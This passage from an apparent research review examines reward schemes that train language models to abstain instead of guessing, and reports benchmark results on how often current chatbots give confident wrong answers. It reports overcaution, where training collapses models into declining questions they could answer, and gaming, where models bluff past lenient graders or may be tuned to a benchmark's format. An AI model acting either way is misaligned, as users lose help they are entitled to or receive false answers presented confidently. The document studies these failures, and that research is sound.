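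Developers often add a second term, the KL penalty, to keep a model close to its original version. Its pull back towards answering fades at the same time as the first term, because both are multiplied by the same factor. The average reward climbs from below zero towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so a developer watching the training curve sees what looks like steady improvement.

The theory requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstaining must be one of the model's options during training, and different questions must share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer. Because they share this mechanism, training on hard questions can make the model abstain on easy ones too.

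Experiments by Che and colleagues support this. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 questions of a kind it answered well. Its median probability of answering dropped from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, yet when they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten training steps, then recovered after more than 6,000, though they trained it only once.

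These conditions are somewhat artificial. The researchers chose a training mixture on which answering every question loses points, and they made the model decide with its first token whether to abstain. They haven't tested refusals that the model words freely.

They also have to explain why TruthRL didn't collapse, and suggest that retrieved documents may have let the model gain points on average by answering everything. The published test results fit this. Before training, Llama with documents got 48.8% of CRAG right and 43.5% wrong, a net gain of about 5 points per 100 questions. On Natural Questions, in Gao and colleagues' test without documents, the same model lost about 17 points. But losing points on average only makes a collapse possible, not certain. Qwen without documents also lost about 17 points on CRAG before training, yet it ended up abstaining on only two-thirds of those questions.

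Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not have the intended effect when training normalizes rewards within a group of responses. If seven of eight responses are abstentions, the single answer gets an advantage of +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 points should make the model abstain below 82% confidence, but once answers are rare it acts like a penalty of 1, and training encourages answers that are only 60% likely to be right.

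### Rewards that follow the model's success rate

The ternary reward gives an abstention the same score whether or not the model could have answered. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues tried to correct this by sampling 256 responses to each question before training and giving full marks for abstaining if none was right. The change lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to outdated labels, since a model can learn during training to answer questions it previously couldn't.

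KARL updates the labels continuously. If any response in the current group is right, it treats the question as solvable, and abstentions get −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions get +1. This alone doesn't avoid the trap, because an abstention among seven wrong answers still has an advantage of +2.6. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions produce no training signal. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

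They trained the models only on Natural Questions but also tested them on TriviaQA and BioASQ (biomedicine). The cells again show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and test | Before training | Binary | Ternary | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 35 / 12 / 54 | 43 / 17 / 41 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 72 / 27 / 1 | 77 / 23 / 0 | 61 / 6 / 32 | 68 / 9 / 24 |
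| Llama, BioASQ | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 | 39 / 4 / 57 | 58 / 10 / 33 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23 / 45 / 33 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 12 / 5 / 83 | 26 / 24 / 50 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 50 / 33 / 17 | 64 / 36 / 0 | 39 / 9 / 52 | 52 / 17 / 31 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43 / 35 / 22 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 25 / 7 / 68 | 43 / 22 / 35 |

KARL keeps accuracy close to its level before training or slightly above it, while the ternary reward lowers accuracy in every row. But KARL leaves more wrong answers than the ternary reward. If the score is right answers minus wrong answers, KARL scores higher in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores 2 points and the ternary reward 7.

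Gao and colleagues report a much larger advantage in that row, 51 to 26, because they use a different reliability score:

(1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × right

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) criticise what appears to be the same score for encouraging hallucination. A small example supports their criticism. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 right and abstains on the other 90 scores 0.19. If it answers 40 of those 90 wrongly instead of abstaining, its score rises to 0.35. The separate figures for right, wrong and abstained responses are a better guide than this score.

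The result seems to depend mostly on the first training stage. When the researchers left it out and used the new reward throughout, Llama got 36% of Natural Questions right and 14% wrong, close to the ternary result. When they used the binary reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

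Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward and adjust the advantage of each abstention after normalization. They add 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right, so the adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all did. They adjust the advantage because changing the reward itself shifted the group mean and weakened the signal for right answers to hard questions. Changing the reward lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

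They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Its main score, F1, is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should decline and on few others. Llama had a higher F1 than with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and its accuracy was nearly unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). The results don't include an overall error rate.

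Winning 17 of 31 comparisons in a single training run is weak evidence. The paper's averages also conflict, because one table gives the ternary reward an F1 of 72.45, while another comparison lists TIAR's 71.9 as the highest. The adjustment also doesn't protect against collapse, and pushes the model harder toward it by raising the advantage of an abstention among seven wrong answers from 2.6 to 3.6.

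### Adjusting the credit for an abstention

A developer can also give abstentions a fixed reward and tune its size. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of *r* on two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, using multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

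| Credit *r* | Threshold | Granite (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Qwen responded gradually, but Granite went from abstaining on 7% of questions to abstaining on all of them over a fairly small range of settings. A developer would have to find the right setting for each model by trial and error. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

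Training had the opposite failure on mathematics problems without answer options. Granite almost never abstained on them before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and after training with a credit of −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5, this model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Before any training, with abstention allowed, Granite had got 46% right and 54% wrong. Assigning the "I don't know" answers based on what Granite got wrong, rather than at random, worked less well, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers think this was because it put "I don't know" in about 60% of the examples.

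Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, present AWA-RL, a method that varies the credit for abstaining by question. They apply it to a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before it responds. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Before training, they estimate the chance *p* that the model will answer each question correctly, using a version trained without credit for abstaining. The basic credit for an abstention is then 1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ (gamma) is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. For a question with *p* = 0.3, the credit is 0.7 at γ = 1 and about 0.21 at γ = 0.2. With this basic credit, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above 50% at γ = 1, or above roughly 25% at γ = 0.2. The method also lowers the credit when the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it when the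 model abstains less often.

Qwen2.5 7B first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model, then trained on 5,000 questions. These results are averages over three sets of questions that require several facts: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Credit for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
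| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 46% | 16% | 38% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 makes about as many errors as a fixed credit of 0.2 but gives 4 more right answers per 100 questions. The benefit is smaller at stricter settings. With γ = 0.5, it gives between 1 and 2 more right answers per 100 questions than a fixed credit of 0.4, but the number of wrong answers rises by about the same amount.

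Without the worked examples, a fixed credit of just 0.05 made the model decline 99.9% of questions, even though an answer with a 10% chance of being right has twice that expected reward. The cause was group normalization, which gives a single abstention among seven wrong answers worth 0 an advantage of +2.6 whether its credit is 0.05 or 0.5. AWA-RL avoided this collapse even without worked examples, and with γ = 0.2 the model got 46% of questions right and 30% wrong.

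### Paying for honest confidence

All of these rewards make the model choose between answering and abstaining while it trains. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove that choice. Their method, RLCR, makes the model answer every question and state a confidence *q*. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% costs 0.64. A wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

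Damani and colleagues prove that a model doesn't maximize its reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, even though this avoids the Brier penalty. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model reports *p*, and that maximum is *p*². A deliberate error therefore gets a reward of at most 0, while an answer with any chance of being right gets more on average if the model reports that chance accurately.

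Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence reports lack this property. If we replaced the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one used in pretraining, an answer reported honestly as 50% likely to be right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They compared RLCR with a binary reward, and with a separate classifier trained to predict when the binary-reward model was right.

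| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the binary reward, the model apparently gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. It was right on 63% of the questions, and its calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share it got wrong. RLCR removed most of that calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

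RLCR doesn't make a model abstain, so a developer still has to apply a threshold to its stated confidence. This should work well on questions like those in training. On other subjects, stated confidence and accuracy differed by 21 points on average, so answers given with 75% confidence could be right much less often. A threshold also requires right answers to tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. When one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer were picked at random, the RLCR model had given the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

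Che and colleagues recommend the same general design to counter collapse, because a model that always answers can't learn to stop answering during training. But they would give correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. With equal weights, a model that reports its confidence accurately gains only 0.0025 in expected reward when its accuracy on a hard question rises from 0% to 5%, so the reward hardly encourages progress on the hardest questions. Doubling the weight on correctness raises the gain to 0.0525.

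When the double weight was tested on the mixture that had made the smaller Qwen model stop answering, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions answered after applying a threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so this doesn't show that the model's stated percentages would have worked as well.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, also apply the threshold outside the model, but they do so while the model is still writing. A small network uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the final answer is to be right, and stops the response if the estimate falls below the value of an abstention. The language model does not have to be retrained. On olympiad mathematics, Phi-3 got 16% of all problems right. When the system withheld 90% of Phi-3's responses,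 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested.

### From thresholds to the Brier penalty

The ternary reward trains a model for a single confidence threshold, 50%. Reinforced hesitation raises the threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong answers while keeping the reward for abstaining at 0. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, in which the user specifies a risk level *t* and abstaining earns a reward of 2*t* − 1. Right answers earn +1 and wrong answers −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *t*. This method builds the threshold stated in the open rubric into the training reward.

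RLCR looks different from these methods but amounts to training for every threshold at once. The score for a hedged answer, averaged over all thresholds, was (1 + *c* − (*q* − *c*)²)/2, which is half of (1 + RLCR's reward). The derivation is short and doesn't come from Damani and colleagues' paper. The model answers at thresholds below *q* and earns *t* for abstaining at those above:

- The abstentions contribute the integral of *t* from *q* to 1, which is (1 − *q*²)/2.
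- If the answer is right, the thresholds below *q* contribute a further *q*.
- If the answer is wrong, they contribute nothing.

RLCR's reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Adding 1 to each and halving gives *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 and (1 − *q*²)/2. These are the same two averages, so a model that maximizes one score also maximizes the other.

With Wu and colleagues' values of +1, 2*t* − 1 and −1, the reward averaged over *t* equals RLCR's reward exactly. A developer who drew *t* at random for each training question would therefore reward the same behaviour as RLCR, provided the model's confidence and choice of answer didn't depend on *t*. The two methods could still train the model differently, because only RLCR makes it answer every time.

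### New subjects and larger models

Developers need a model to abstain sensibly on questions unlike those it trained on, but the accuracy lost on such questions varies a good deal. In Gao and colleagues' test, training Llama with the ternary reward on only general questions lowered its accuracy on biomedical ones by about 17 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 64% to 53% as abstention rose from 2% to 28%, whereas KARL kept accuracy at 62.5%.

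Performance held up better on school mathematics. Wei and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly after TruthRL training, from 83.0% to 84.6%, with only 2.7% abstentions. A version fine-tuned on relabelled examples, following R-Tuning, declined to answer 91.3% of the same problems. Although reinforcement learning can cause over-abstention, fine-tuning can evidently cause more of it.

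An and Xu's own method has a similar drawback. The model labels each answer "sure" or "unsure" and earns a reward when the label matches how many of its ten sampled answers agree. An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4% on questions like those in training, but fell from 37.1% to 21.7% on Natural Questions and from 65.3% to 52.4% on science exam questions.

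Zhang and colleagues point out that some users may lose more than others. Language models are usually less accurate on minority cultures and topics covered mostly in less common languages. A reward tied to the model's success rate could train it to decline those questions more often, so people who ask them would get less help. That is still better than giving them false answers, but average accuracy doesn't show the disparity.

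The main results in all of these studies come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly Llama and Qwen models. Larger models know more, so fewer of their training groups would consist entirely of wrong answers, and collapse might be less of a problem. The larger of Jha and colleagues' two models tolerated a higher credit for abstaining, but it also came from a different company, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

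### Graders that accept bluffs

Grader errors can weaken the incentive to abstain. KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL all use another language model to mark answers during training, and such graders accept some confident wrong answers, as they do on benchmarks. If a grader accepts one in ten wrong answers, even an answer with no chance of being right has a higher expected reward than an abstention when the abstention credit is only 0.05. Under the ternary reward, the same error rate lowers the confidence a model needs before answering is the better choice from 50% to about 44%.

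KARL would be especially sensitive to such grading errors. If the grader wrongly accepts one made-up answer in a group of eight, the question counts as solvable, and every honest abstention in the group gets −1 instead of +1.

Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the grader in both training and testing, and cite 82.3% accuracy for it against human labels. TruthRL looks less vulnerable to a grader's errors. When Wei and colleagues had three larger models from different companies mark its answers, the share of CRAG answers marked wrong stayed between 18% and 20%, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned one grader's quirks, though the same bluffs could fool all three.

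Vague, hedged answers cause a related problem for RLCR and similar methods. If a grader gives them credit, the model no longer earns the most reward by reporting its true confidence. Che and colleagues therefore limit their claims to answers that a program can check. RLCR's HotpotQA experiment met that condition because it required an exact match with the reference answer.

Even a perfect grader can't tell whether a right answer came from knowledge or a lucky guess. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time. If a developer applied KARL's rule to such questions, most of the ones the model knew nothing about would count as solvable, and the model would be penalized for saying "I don't know".

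## How current models score when wrong answers cost points

The experiments with training rewards mostly used small open models, so they don't show whether the chatbots most people use have become more likely to say "I don't know". That requires testing current models, and new ones as they come out, on a test that scores a wrong answer below an abstention. Jackson and colleagues have done this with AA-Omniscience since November 2025.

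### A test that deducts points

At launch the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested candidаtes on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. For example, the correct answer to a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, is Faulkner County. The grading instructions give "Polk County" as an example of a wrong answer, and hardly anyone could spot the error without looking up the case.

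The models have no search tools. The launch prompt told them to give only the answer, or to be clear if they didn't know it, because admitting this was better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt warns against errors, but it isn't an open rubric because it doesn't state the points.

The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so the confidence threshold is 50%. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and the conditional error rate, which it calls the "hallucination rate". Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, which is often the easiest figure to interpret.

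The grader is lenient towards hedging. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the response counts as an abstention, even though Ginet is right. Refusals for other reasons, such as reluctance to discuss medicine, also count as abstentions.

### Results from November 2025 to November 2026

Of the 36 models tested at launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead. In practice, even the most cautious model declined only 58% of the questions.

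Scores were low partly because the questions were chosen to be hard, so they don't mean that these models were wrong about half the time in ordinary use. Comparisons between models, or between dates on the same questions, are more informative. The table combines the launch results, Jackson and colleagues' standings of 24 April and 5 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) as of 1 November.

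| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

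The best net score on the original questions rose from 5 to 44 in ten months. The last row comes from a revised test, version 1.1, so the step from 44 to 54 doesn't measure progress. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, though Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

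In November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48 and Fable 5.1 was third with 46. A different set of 3,000 similar questions would typically shift scores like these by about 1.5 points. Carbon's lead is larger than that, but the order of the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

The 1% in September came from a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can store few expert facts, so it presumably reached 1% by declining to answer almost every question.

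### Similar accuracy, very different errors

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026 but only the third-highest net score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives the model's conditional error rate as 86%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. There were 43 such questions in every 100, so the model gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. The same number follows from Artificial Analysis' own figures, since an accuracy of 57% minus a net score of 20 is 37.

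The same kind of calculation works for other models. The figures below are per 100 questions, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The last two rows are from version 1.1 and the others from version 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
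| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed about equal knowledge on this test, but GPT-5.5 attempted nearly every question and gave 15 more wrong answers per 100. If it got the same instructions as the models tested at launch, it had been told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

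The scores depend on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a later version, GPT-5.5 would beat Claude Opus 4.7 by about 3 points but still trail Gemini. If the penalty were 3 points, all three would score below zero, because each was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ even more. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Fable. About 93% of Carbon's definite answers are right, so its score would stay above zero even at a penalty of 9 points. In the *Nature* experiment with stated rules, all four frontier models scored below zero at a penalty of 3 points, but they were answering SimpleQA questions, so the results are only loosely comparable.

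Carbon is the clearest evidence so far that a model can be strong and also decline a large share of what it doesn't know. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional error rate, but it is a much less accurate model. Gemini 4 Argon declines an even larger share of what it doesn't know than Carbon does. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 46, which with a conditional error rate of 4% puts its accuracy at no more than about 48%. Argon therefore gives only 2 to 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, but at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon.

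When Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the table, doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. High accuracy goes with frequent guessing in some current models but not in others, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

### Size, and the pattern of 2024

Zhou and colleagues found that avoidance fell as models grew, and that larger tuned models did not give fewer wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience launch results are partly similar. Among models with published parameter counts, accuracy rose clearly with size, but the conditional error rate did not consistently fall. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional error rate was only 51%. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron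 Nano also beat some models of its size or larger.

The Claude models at launch come closest to the older pattern. Haiku, the smaller model, got 16 questions in 100 right and about 22 wrong. Opus, the larger one, got 36 right and about 31 wrong. Although Opus gave far more correct answers, it also made more errors because it attempted many more questions. Size isn't the only difference between the two, and Anthropic may have trained them differently.

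OpenAI's successive models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 gave 37. GPT-6 Astra gave at most about 21, because it had a net score of 44 in September and an accuracy of no more than about 65%, the third-highest figure at the time. GPT-5.5 made about a quarter fewer errors than GPT-5, but its conditional error rate was higher, at 86% compared with 81%. Astra's conditional error rate was 60% or less.

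These results are also hard to compare with the 2024 study because Zhou and colleagues used ordinary requests that didn't invite the model to abstain, whereas the AA-Omniscience prompt did. A model could do well on this benchmark and still guess when a user asks a question without offering that option.

### Questions without an invitation to abstain

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, it put questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. It then checked by hand the responses to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

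The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current rate of support for asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

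One of Gemini's errors shows how correct data can lead to a plausible but false answer. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that the model had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is right, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August. Gemini could have answered that it had no official figure for the half-year and shown how it calculated its estimate.

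Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the main problem was that chatbots answered in the same confident tone whether the answer was correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. The examples here fit his comment, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such errors, and the summary findings don't include a count of abstentions. Many of the failures also concern facts that changed recently. Looking things up might fix those more directly than abstaining would, and Morris asks companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources.

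Confidently worded errors matter more if people act on them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, notes that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. They overlook signs of error or assume the system's judgement is better than their own.

### How far the scoring has changed

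AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, has had some influence because Artificial Analysis counts it in its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, which Kalai and colleagues had listed among the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI publicizes the index in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which names AA-Omniscience as one of the index's ten components.

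Its weight is small, though. In version 5.0.1 of the index, the company counts accuracy and the conditional error rate separately instead of using the net score.

| Component | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Right answers |
| AA-Omniscience, conditional error rate | 5% | A low share of wrong answers among responses that aren't right |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | Right answers |
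| CritPt v2 (physics research problems) | 10% | Right answers |
| Two Terminal-Bench tests (computer and science tasks) | 25% | Passing every check on a task |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 15% | Meeting the criteria, with zero for failing an essential check |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Meeting criteria and beating other models' work |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | Objectives completed, with zero for breaking a safeguard |
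| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Meeting every criterion |

Only 5% of the index directly rewards abstaining instead of guessing wrong. AutomationBench-AA has a similar incentive, but only once a model has earned some credit. A model that has completed half of a task's objectives loses that credit if it then breaks a safeguard, so it may do better to stop. A model that has completed none has no credit to lose. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, a piece of work with a serious hallucination scores zero, the same as handing in nothing, so a model can't lose points by guessing instead of abstaining.

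Using the conditional error rate in this way can lower a model's index score when the model improves. A model with the same results as Claude Fable 5.1 (68 right, 22 wrong and 10 abstentions) earns 6.8 index points for accuracy and 1.6 for its conditional error rate, 8.4 in total. If the next version correctly answered the ten questions that the first one declined and was otherwise identical, it would earn 7.8 points for accuracy and none for the conditional error rate, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer. Its total would fall by 0.6 points. The net score would be a better choice for the index, because it would rise from 46 to 56.

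AA-Omniscience also counts in rankings for particular professions. Its business questions make up 25% of the index for finance and accounting in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

HLE-Diamond, a corrected selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, measures only accuracy, even though its prompt asks for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis could use those scores to reward models for reporting their confidence accurately, for example with the Brier penalty, without changing the prompt.

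Researchers have tried open rubrics in their own experiments, but none of the tests in the index has one, judging by Artificial Analysis' published methodology.

### Why better scores don't prove that the new scoring worked

The new test may not have caused the improvement in scores since its launch, because a net score also rises when a model knows more. GPT-5 would score about −10 and GPT-5.5 scored 20, but GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely to guess when it didn't have the right answer. All of the 30-point gain could have come from additional knowledge.

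The fall in the best models' conditional error rates is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but it has other possible causes. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a low rate on the day the benchmark launched, so Anthropic can't have been responding to it. Companies may also have adopted better training methods or heard complaints from customers who lost money through errors. And the lowest rate in a growing list of models will tend to fall even if the typical model stays the same.

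A developer might also tune a model to this particular test. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions to help companies improve their models. Memorised answers don't seem to be a major problem in the new version, since scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But a model that had learned to abstain whenever it saw a short, obscure question in this format would do equally well on both sets, so the comparison can't rule out that kind of tuning.

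The release of GPT-5.5 is some evidence that the new scoring does not yet have much influence on developers. AA-Omniscience was already part of the index when OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI described the index in its announcement, yet the model attempted about 94% of questions. This doesn't show that penalties have no effect. OpenAI may have started training long before AA-Omniscience joined the index, or may have decided that a few index points weren't worth more abstentions. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know what OpenAI's staff looked at when they chose which version to release.
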